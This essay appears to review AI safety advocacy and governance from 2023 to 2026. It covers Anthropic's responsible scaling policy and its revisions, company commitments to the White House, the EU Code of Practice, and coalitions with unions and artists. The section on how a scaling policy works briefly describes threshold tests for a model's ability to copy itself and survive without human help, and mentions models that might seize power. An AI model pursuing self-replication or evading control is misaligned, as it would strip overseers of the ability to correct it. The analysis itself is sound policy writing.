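Advocates still disagree, and the argument now centers on Anthropic. In *AISN #85*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described a clash over whether to persuade developers to stop making their models more capable or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. People who favor a responsible leader hope that it can set safety standards for the rest of the industry and advise governments from experience. Their opponents think that a responsible company in the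 race still pushes its competitors to develop AI faster.

Some of the old disagreements about a pause have survived almost unchanged. Katja Grace, a researcher known for surveying AI experts about risk, listed several in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). Many of her peers worry about regulating too much, while she thinks regulating too little would be far worse. Some fear that society would never restart AI development after stopping it. She compares this to a person on fire refusing to be put out in case they never get warm again. She also thinks advocates exaggerate the danger of involving the public.

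The demands have become less exotic. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Dario Amodei had published the most detailed plan of any AI executive for a coordinated slowdown, including government regulation and cooperation with China. Altman also supported pacing development, though other technology leaders resisted the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed that the United States and China agree to pause frontier training until safety research had made enough progress. According to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, many readers praised the proposal as the most detailed plan so far, and many others called it unrealistic.

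Working together also has drawbacks. Leicht argues that the broad coalition that fought the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI is good at delaying bills but would struggle to agree on one to support. Unions and child safety groups, for example, would not accept preemption of state laws in return for narrow rules on frontier AI. He suspects that safety advocates' opposition scared some lawmakers away from a House bill by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, though he doubts it would have passed otherwise.

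On November 18, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety took a side in the dispute its newsletter had described. It led *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. The Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) the same day. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

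Nate Soares signed it, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who helped found a movement for building AI faster. George Hotz also signed. Howard had once cited Hotz's plan for home-built training machines as a reason licensing would fail. The signers agreed that Anthropic should not be trusted with so much power, which is close to what Howard had said in 2023 about licensed companies. As with the extinction statement, they could agree on the warning because it did not ask any government to act.

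## Did support for voluntary commitments help companies avoid regulation?

Some critics think safety advocates' praise for the promises companies made in 2023 gave politicians an excuse not to legislate. Some evidence from Europe supports this, but little from the United States does. Later laws also took much of their content from the promises. The promises did less to restrain the companies themselves. Anthropic, the first company to promise that it would stop if its safeguards fell behind, withdrew that promise in February 2026.

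### How a scaling policy works

The first scaling policy, from Anthropic (2023), consisted of if-then rules. If a model became capable of something dangerous, the company had to have particular safeguards in place or stop.

Anthropic sorted models into "AI safety levels", modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. It put its own model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. Such models could sometimes give information relevant to biological weapons, but not reliably enough to be much help. The policy covered only catastrophes that a model directly caused, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

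A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. It would also qualify if it averaged a 50 percent success rate on tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

Anthropic promised to test for these abilities every three months, and whenever a model's "effective compute" had quadrupled. Effective compute is a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods. Because a model could become dangerous between two tests, Anthropic wanted the tests to raise an alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. For example, if the danger begins at 60 units, the alarm should go off at 10. If a model doesn't set it off at 9 units, Anthropic tests again at 36, and the alarm goes off well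 before 60.

At level 3, Anthropic could continue training only if its security was likely to keep out criminals and terrorists and would make it expensive even for a state to steal the model's weights. It could release the model only after leading experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it, spending dozens of hours on each type of threat.

If a test set off an alarm before the security was ready, Anthropic would pause training. It could resume if a closer look showed a false alarm, or once the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would immediately lock down its weights and senior executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

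The policy left the company some discretion. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4, and promised only to do so before training a level 3 model. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the company's directors. In an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, Anthropic might loosen the restrictions. Nobody outside the company could force it to follow the policy.

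### The dispute of autumn 2023

Anthropic developed its policy with ARC Evals, a research group that tests models for dangerous capabilities and is now called METR. A week later, the group published its own explanation, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, in which it predicted that good policies would significantly reduce the risk of a catastrophe if companies widely adopted them. It also expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient" and said they were no substitute for regulation. The group edited this passage a month after publication because readers had worried that it would seem to be offering a substitute, which suggests that the early critics' concern was reasonable.

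Christiano believed that scaling policies made effective regulation more likely, and said he would have had significant reservations if he had thought they made it less likely. A published policy lets outsiders see whether a company's precautions are adequate and press for better ones. It also gives regulators working procedures to build on. Christiano guessed that very good policies could cut the risk about tenfold, though he thought people could fairly object to calling a company "responsible" if it still imposed a 1 percent risk of extinction. A worldwide, enforced pause would have reduced the risk further, but he considered it unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger.

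Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), gave the fullest account of how promises might turn into law. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) imagined that companies would first promise to stop at certain thresholds, and that governments would see the system working and make it compulsory. Later, before training a model that might be able to seize power, a company would have to show that it understood what was happening inside the model. If it couldn't, it would not be allowed to proceed until researchers solved the problem.

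Hubinger thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which 80 percent of companies had accepted a standard and the rest were pressing on without it. He also argued that political influence grows with use, since presidents who get one bill through Congress find the next one easier. He thought pause campaigners were asking for something too vague to act on. He said they should work out what would have to be true for a pause to end, and demand that companies and governments write that condition into scaling policies.

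One critic, who had worked on AI standards and studied safety rules in dangerous industries, compared the policies with ordinary risk management. Nuclear regulators start by deciding how much risk is acceptable. American reactor designs, for example, may have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Anthropic gave no such number. It called some dangers "unlikely" without saying whether that meant one in ten or one in a thousand, so if something went wrong, nobody could tell whether the company had been careless or unlucky. The word "responsible" also implied, before anyone had run the tests, that it was safe to continue. The critic expected companies to promote a weak version of the idea, and politicians to accept it because it seemed to offer safety without slowing progress.

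Akash Wasil, Miotti's co-author on *Taking control*, feared that companies would use the policies to keep governments from intervening. In *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI*, Wasil (2023) described a company that needs two years to make its system safe but fears that a competitor is only two months behind, and so would feel pressure to break its policy and continue. Wasil did not object to companies making promises, but he did not want those promises to distract governments from binding regulation.

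Some of what companies said at the time supports his suspicion. A reader commenting on *RSPs are pauses done right* quoted an October 2023 podcast interview in which Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's policy and called a pause an "extreme position" that didn't make much sense to him. Amodei was offering the policy as an alternative to a pause, though not to all regulation, since he had supported some regulation before the Senate that July.

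### Displacement or stepping stone?

If voluntary commitments displaced laws, there should be evidence that some officials cited them as a reason not to legislate, and that companies offered them in place of rules. If the commitments instead helped bring about laws, later laws should borrow from them, and the commitments should have lasted long enough for governments to copy them.

When a government copies a company's voluntary policy into law, the shared language is weaker evidence than it seems about whether the policy helped the company avoid regulation. The government may have learned something useful from the policy, or the company may have persuaded it to ask for nothing stronger. It therefore matters whether the law adds any obligation that the company could not withdraw on its own.

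### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

The July 2023 commitments are fairly easy to check because many companies signed almost the same text. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a peer-reviewed conference paper. The signatories were the original seven companies, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

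The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. Two of them separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73, while Apple scored 13. The original seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the September group averaged 45.

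Companies did worst at protecting their models' weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was about 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but that is too high to match the individual scores it describes.) This weakness is serious because anyone who steals a model's weights can cheaply train away its safeguards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for all the dangers listed in the commitments, and only they got credit for sharing information with the government.

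A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its word, because companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and some had good reasons to keep security details private. High scores can mislead too, since several companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio because they didn't make models that produced any. The scores also can't show what companies would have done if they had made no commitments.

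The White House created no system for checking the commitments, so companies risked little by signing them. Wang and colleagues point out that many were also too vague to check. One was a general promise to protect children, and Meta earned the point for it by working with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

### What happened to the promise to pause

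Anthropic's policy was much more specific than the White House commitments, so changes to it are easier to follow.

| Version | What Anthropic said about stopping |
| --- | --- |
| September 2023 | It would pause if its safeguards weren't ready, and would loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | It would still not train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards, but might lower its requirements if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
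| February 2026 | It made no promise to pause, and turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry |
| April 2026 | It remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate |

The policy did affect what the company built. To meet the level 3 standard, it developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025, it activated its level 3 safeguards, but also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

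Anthropic also published a list of its shortfalls in the first year. One round of tests was three days late, which hardly matters. More seriously, it had not designed its tests in one area to provide the sixfold safety margin that the testing schedule relied on to catch a dangerous model in time. It also had no technique that could measure such a margin with confidence.

In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy, giving three main reasons (Anthropic, 2026): tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and some planned safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing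 development*. Wasil had predicted in 2023 that competition would have this effect.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, later said that a promise to pause regardless of what others did "was never the intent." This is hard to reconcile with the first version, in which Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he called the whole matter one of trust.

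The best defense of the change is that a promise nobody will keep does harm. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer it to a pledge the company would ignore. They also thought that if no company can realistically be careful alone, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for strong laws.

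Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it would try to meet. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. In October, almost three months ahead of schedule, the company finished building a system for finding holes in its safeguards against biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Promises like these are easier to keep because they don't require a company to fall behind its competitors.

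Other companies did much the same. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both set out conditions for holding back development, and in 2025 both companies added that their precautions might depend on what competitors did. By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks. Hubinger was right that companies would copy one another, but the three leading companies later made their promises depend on what their rivals did.

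### Tests with no power to stop a release

In 2023 advocates also put a lot of hope in governments testing models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models, and later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested a new model from each company before it came out. But neither institute could delay a release, whatever it found.

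Critics complain that such evaluations became a substitute for rules. A test can show that a model can provide instructions for making a pathogen, but someone must decide beforehand how to respond to that result. Under a scaling policy, the company makes that decision and can later change it.

Rishi Sunak openly put testing ahead of legislation. In a speech days before the Bletchley summit, he said Britain would not "rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand, and said his government was instead building the ability to evaluate models. Safety advocates had helped to establish the need for more evidence, and Sunak used that need as a reason to wait. He was not relying on companies' promises, because he did not trust them to check their own work.

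Waiting makes sense if tests soon give clear answers, but in biology, at least, they haven't. By 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were ambiguous too. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

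In 2023 Anthropic hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. It now says this mostly didn't happen, because its own uncertainty made its case weak. A government that waits for conclusive tests may therefore wait a very long time.

The work on evaluations was still worth doing, because a law that restricts dangerous models needs some way to identify them, and METR had always hoped that company tests would become practice for regulation. The better criticism is that advocates could have pressed for a legal duty to test, and for powers to act on the results, while the science was still developing. Aviation and nuclear regulators started work before they knew how to measure every danger.

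### From company policy to European law

The strongest evidence for Hubinger's argument that voluntary commitments are a stepping stone to regulation comes from the European Union. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. But the Act leaves most of the details to a Code of Practice.

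Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from companies, academics and civil society, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups on safety. A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing and following the Code, or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

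That chapter resembles a scaling policy. It requires a company to write a safety framework, define levels of risk, test its models against them and describe the safeguards for each level. Before releasing a model, the company must send regulators a report on the risks.

The Code also fills two gaps that critics had found in the company policies. A company has to set criteria in advance for how much risk is acceptable and justify them, which is roughly what the standards expert had asked for in 2023. It may continue developing or selling a model only if the risks are acceptable by those criteria. Companies still propose their own criteria, so the Code's effect depends heavily on how strict the regulators are. But the Act lets regulators fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, and enforcement is due to begin in August 2026.

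Anthropic could drop its voluntary promise to pause in February 2026, but as a signatory it still had to meet the Code's conditions for going ahead. It keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. A company can quickly rewrite its own policy, but it would have to defend a weaker legal framework to a regulator.

Company policies shaped much of the Code's content, but they are not the reason the law exists. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament asked for rules on foundation models in June 2023, three months before Anthropic published its policy. When negotiators agreed on the Act that December, no other company had published a full scaling policy. Europe had already decided to regulate when it found that the companies' policies offered a convenient way to do it.

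The United States had no such law that still needed details, so the same policies had less effect there. California and New York have since required large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic counts both laws among its policy's successes. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but Williams and Freund also describe company frameworks as a foundation for these laws. Critics can reply that the states mostly wrote into law what leading companies were already doing. Anthropic concedes that talk of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction" at the federal level by early 2026.

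Some people who liked Hubinger's plan lost confidence in it for this reason. In early 2025, one reader of *RSPs are pauses done right* saw no likely way to get good policies at 80 percent of companies in time, or to get durable American regulation even if that happened. The reader thought the AI Act came closest to what Hubinger had described, but doubted that Europe had enough power over American companies to make it last.

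### Did anyone cite promises as a reason not to legislate?

The clearest attempt to replace legal requirements with company commitments came during the final negotiations over the AI Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They argued that binding rules would hold back European companies. Safety advocates and their allies fought the proposal, and negotiators kept binding rules in the final deal three weeks later.

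The three governments were mainly trying to protect their own AI companies, such as France's Mistral, and did not need to learn about self-regulation from Anthropic or METR. Still, the episode shows that Wasil was right to worry about how governments might use the idea.

Companies have also tried to use voluntary agreements to gain exemptions from regulation. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The Code is backed by law, but the federal agreements were not, so under OpenAI's proposal a company could have avoided California's binding rules by signing a voluntary agreement.

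In the United States in 2023, however, officials mostly treated the promises as a first step. The companies' commitments to the White House were to last until regulations on the same issues took effect, and Biden said when he announced them that managing the risks of AI would require new laws. Blumenthal and Hawley then proposed licensing, and Biden issued his executive order three months after the announcement. Responsible scaling could apparently appeal to politicians whether or not they wanted a law. METR noted that a California state senator, who did, had mentioned it in a press release, and that Britain's technology secretary, whose government did not, had mentioned it in a speech.

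The Senate working group's roadmap comes closest to an American example of voluntary commitments displacing regulation. It urged companies to test their models but proposed no law requiring them to. Companies' existing testing policies may have made it easier for the senators to stop there, but the other obstacles in Congress are enough to explain the result. No prominent member of Congress seems to have abandoned a frontier AI bill because companies had made promises.

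Advocates could have lowered the risk that voluntary commitments would displace regulation with little effort. METR could have stated its warning about regulation more clearly from the start, and every group that praised a scaling policy could have published the law it wanted at the same time. Some called for regulation in general terms, but as with licensing, few had written down what it should require.

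Amodei did something like this three years later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, 2026, outlined principles for a federal law and described steps Anthropic was already taking to follow them. Amodei still rejected a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. But he wanted the law to require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators who work inside companies with nearly the same access as employees, an idea that a White House accord had also endorsed. He also wanted limits on how fast companies could use AI to improve AI.

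Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The company was voluntarily carrying out a limited pause nine months after giving up its promise to pause.

Anthropic's voluntary commitment was also weaker than the law its CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed. Amodei proposed legally requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic chose a 14-day wait for itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

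## Did advocates pass up allies in labor, the arts and civil rights?

While safety advocates were meeting senators in 2023, Hollywood was on strike over AI, artists were suing AI companies, and civil rights groups were fighting algorithms that helped decide whom to hire or arrest. These groups had the large memberships and long political experience that safety advocates lacked, but the advocates made little effort to join them. They could have allied on a few shared demands, but it would have been hard, because many of these groups thought talk of extinction served the AI companies. An alliance would also have brought few of the Republican votes that a federal AI law needed.

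### What the strikers won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of film and television writers, began its strike on May 2, the day after Hinton's warning. Writers wanted better pay from streaming, but AI also became one of the main disputes. VICE's *The Hollywood writers strike is over* reports that the studios rejected a proposal to keep AI from writing or rewriting scripts and instead offered annual meetings about technology. The strike ended on September 27, after 148 days, according to VentureBeat's *Hollywood writers strike ends with first ever protections against AI* (2023).

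By then the writers had won a contract that limited studios' use of AI. According to the WGA's summary, AI can't write or rewrite a script, and studios can't make writers use tools such as ChatGPT. Studios must also tell writers when material they give them comes from AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from the union's western branch, WGAW, explains that someone hired to fix an AI-generated screenplay counts as its first writer, so the studio can't pay them the lower fee for a rewrite. The contract left open whether companies may train AI on writers' scripts.

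SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, began a 118-day strike in July. The Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important Safeguards for Actors Around AI Use* reports that studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and reuse the scans for any purpose. The studios denied this. The final deal required studios to get an actor's "clear and conspicuous" consent to make and use a digital replica, and to pay for the time the actor would otherwise have worked. Its rules for characters that AI generates from scratch were weaker. Studios had to notify the union and might have to bargain.

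Some actors thought the union had settled for too little. The voice actor Brock Powell feared that AI copies of celebrities would take work from voice artists and stunt performers (Los Angeles Times, *SAG-AFTRA members easily ratify new contract after actors' strike*, 2023). Even so, 78 percent of those who voted approved the contract. In 2026 the union got a stricter rule requiring producers to show "significant additional value" before using an AI performer in place of a live one, according to RedShark News (2026).

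Hollywood writers and actors won binding rules on AI in 2023 without going through Congress. They had leverage because the studios couldn't make films without them. Their contracts bind studios, not AI developers, so nobody could have used them to limit a training run. The safety movement could still have benefited indirectly from the strikes by building a working relationship with people who knew how to win a fight about AI.

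### Artists in court and civil rights groups

Artists who had no contract to negotiate went to court. In January 2023, three illustrators sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt over image generators trained on artists' work. The Authors Guild and a group of novelists, including George R.R. Martin, sued OpenAI that September, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December. Such cases are slow, and the Hollywood unions were still filing briefs in the Times case in October 2026, according to the Writers Guild of America West.

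Copyright was an awkward subject for the safety movement because some of its main donors had invested in Anthropic, which agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

Civil rights groups mostly worked on harms that had already happened. In July 2023 New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers to get a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. In August Porcha Woodruff sued Detroit because police had arrested her while she was eight months pregnant, after a false facial recognition match. In December the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, because its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Civil rights groups could use existing discrimination and consumer protection laws in cases like these, an advantage that safety advocates didn't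 have.

### The reply to the pause letter

The most public break came within days of the pause letter. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known 2021 paper that warned that large language models string words together without understanding them, absorb the prejudices in their training data and use a great deal of energy. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote it, had lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper.

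They were unhappy that the letter cited their work. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, told Reuters that the letter presented questionable ideas as given, and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). In a joint reply published on March 31, the co-authors argued that fear of powerful digital minds drew attention away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted companies to document their training data and answer for what their systems produced. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for AI-generated media.

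They also distrusted the letter's backers. The Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, when it gave about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

Safety advocates put extinction first partly because it can't be undone, whereas a court can compensate someone whom an algorithm treated unfairly. Other organizations were also already working on present harms, while only a few hundred people worked on extinction risk. The pause letter, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), did try to reach a wider audience. It asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs" and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

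When CNN asked Hinton in May about Gebru's earlier warnings, he said her concerns were less "existentially serious" than his. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, criticized him for not supporting Gebru and her colleagues when they took risks inside Google.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, those who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. These results about the public don't show how ministers with crowded schedules behave, and ministers were the ethics researchers' main concern.

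### The letter to Rishi Sunak

On October 30, more than 100 organizations and experts told Sunak in an open letter about the Bletchley summit that he had sidelined the "communities and workers most affected by AI". The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. Amnesty International signed, as did the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation.

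The signers called the summit a "closed door event" that focused too much on speculation about remote risks from systems built by companies that wanted to shape the rules. They gave examples of people losing jobs or loans because of an algorithm, and of big technology companies squeezing out small businesses and artists. But they also wrote that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", a view most safety advocates could have accepted.

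Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had said that the venue had room for only 100 guests, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. That limit doesn't explain why the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy got in and the TUC did not. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had signed the letter but also attended. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) announced that the letter's organizers would hold their own discussions at a forum in London the day before the summit.

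Sunak's government drew up the guest list, so safety advocates aren't to blame for it. But they had unusual influence with that government and almost nothing to lose by publicly asking it to invite the TUC. Asking might have shown union leaders that the people worried about extinction were not simply working for the companies.

### Attempts at joint work in 2023

A few people did try to bring the two sides together. In June 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a short paper on policies that would reduce both present and future harms, such as legal liability and closer scrutiny of models before release. The paper drew on proposals from the AI Now Institute, but no joint campaign seems to have followed.

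Some people from outside the movement's usual circle signed the extinction statement. One reader of *Statement on AI extinction*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, was pleased to find the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the Taiwanese digital minister Audrey Tang among the signers. But the statement was a single sentence, and signing it didn't commit anyone to working together.

The October 2023 licensing letter from Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute was more serious. It argued that licensing would help with both present harms and future threats. Encode Justice came from the civil rights side, as Sneha Revanur had founded it as a teenager to oppose the use of algorithms in California's bail decisions. Congress did not act on the letter, but a few months later Encode Justice co-sponsored SB 1047 with the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and a group that campaigns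 against economic inequality. This alliance started small in 2023 and was useful by 2024, which suggests that other alliances could have been useful too.

### Did the interests fit?

They fitted best on measures that would make companies more accountable in general.

| Demand | What safety advocates wanted | What the other groups wanted | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | Developers pay for disasters their models cause | Companies pay for discrimination and other everyday harm | Good |
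| Whistleblower protection | Staff can report dangerous models | Staff can report any abuse | Good |
| Audits | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Tests for bias in hiring, lending and policing | Partial |
| Disclosure | Large training runs and test results | Training data, and the use of AI on workers | Partial |
| Copyright | No common position | Consent and payment for training | Poor |
| Job protection | Seldom a demand | Limits on replacing or firing people by machine | Poor |
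| Size thresholds | Rules for the largest models only | Rules for any system that affects people | Poor |

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2025) promoted a bill to require a person to review any automated decision to discipline or fire a worker, and to give workers access to a year of the data collected about them. Software that ranks warehouse staff by speed needs a tiny fraction of the computing power that triggers Biden's reporting rule, so a law with a threshold set for frontier models would not cover it. The unions' bill would do nothing about a model that could help design a virus.

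Despite the poor fit, a single bill can contain both kinds of rule, and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework covered licensing, facial recognition and children's safety. But every addition brings new opponents. Strong copyright rules would have led the companies most open to licensing to oppose the whole package. Some potential allies also disliked licensing itself. The day before the summit, Mozilla published a joint statement defending openly available models, which a strict licensing system could have kept off the market.

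### Hollywood backs a safety bill

SB 1047 was the first real test of a wider alliance. In September 2024, while the bill awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, a group that helps elect women, wrote to urge him to sign it, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024). The Service Employees International Union, one of the country's largest unions, and the parents' group ParentsTogether Action (2024) also supported it.

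More than 125 actors, directors and musicians then signed a letter of their own, including J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes, Jane Fonda and Pedro Pascal. Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024) reported that they thanked Newsom for new laws protecting artists and told him this one was "about protecting everyone". Some of this support may have come through people the movement already knew. One signer, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, is married to Tasha McCauley, who was on the OpenAI board that briefly fired Altman in 2023.

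The bill did nothing for actors' pay, jobs or likenesses. Their union already had its own protections, because Newsom had signed two laws on digital replicas at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters that month. So a year after the strike, actors were supporting a bill about catastrophes, though it offered them little obvious benefit. Their support is evidence against the view that artists would never have cared about extreme risks.

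Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He did what the actors asked on the subject they knew best, but technology companies and Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi were pressing him to reject this bill.

### From Steve Bannon to the teachers' union

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development was safe and the public strongly supported it. Signers included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Prince Harry. Unlike the extinction statement, this one called for a severe policy. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it, but a much wider range of political figures did.

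The institute then brought together about 90 people, including church leaders, union representatives and both left-wing and pro-Trump activists, at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. The guests didn't know who else was coming until they entered the room, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026).

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) appeared in March with 34 principles. It included a superintelligence ban and addressed childhood, work, family and corporate power. It also called for labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI signed it.

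Some of the declaration's supporters would have been surprising in 2023. The AFL-CIO had signed the letter to Sunak that dismissed talk of existential risk as speculation, but its technology institute later endorsed a ban on superintelligence. Whittaker, who had criticized Hinton, also signed. The *Stochastic Parrots* team objected in 2023 to the idea that society should adapt to AI, and a petition for the declaration, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, makes nearly the same point.

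Some of these people might not have signed in 2023. AI was far less capable then than in 2026, and fear of losing work to it was much less common. The declaration also gave each group something it wanted, which the pause letter barely did. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

Some on the left remain hostile. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) said the latest warnings of extinction had caused "mass panic". They suspected that AI companies wanted to slow down for financial reasons, and thought the government should use the laws it already had. The ethics researchers had been making similar arguments for three years.

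### Data centers and divided unions

The largest group of potential allies barely existed in 2023. By spring 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organizing against data centers, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay that urges safety advocates to work with them. The number had more than doubled in three months. These groups worry about water, electricity bills and who profits, rather than AI in the abstract. But they have had more success at slowing construction than any safety group. They stalled more than $156 billion of planned projects in 2025. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) describes victories in both Democratic and Republican areas, including a statewide moratorium in New York. In November 2026, voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *The AI factions*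 (Gage, 2026).

The protest movement against data centers had not yet formed in 2023, so advocates could hardly have squandered an alliance with it. Stopping a data center in one county also doesn't necessarily make AI safer, because the company can build it somewhere else.

Data centers also show that labor is not a single ally. They provide work for electricians and builders, but many office workers worry about how the AI run there will affect their jobs. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) found blue-collar and white-collar workers increasingly on opposite sides. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reported that AI companies and unions formed a group in September 2026 to promote standards for data centers. In November, the labor organizer Stephen Lerner was still urging unions to join the opposition, in Portside's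 *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026).

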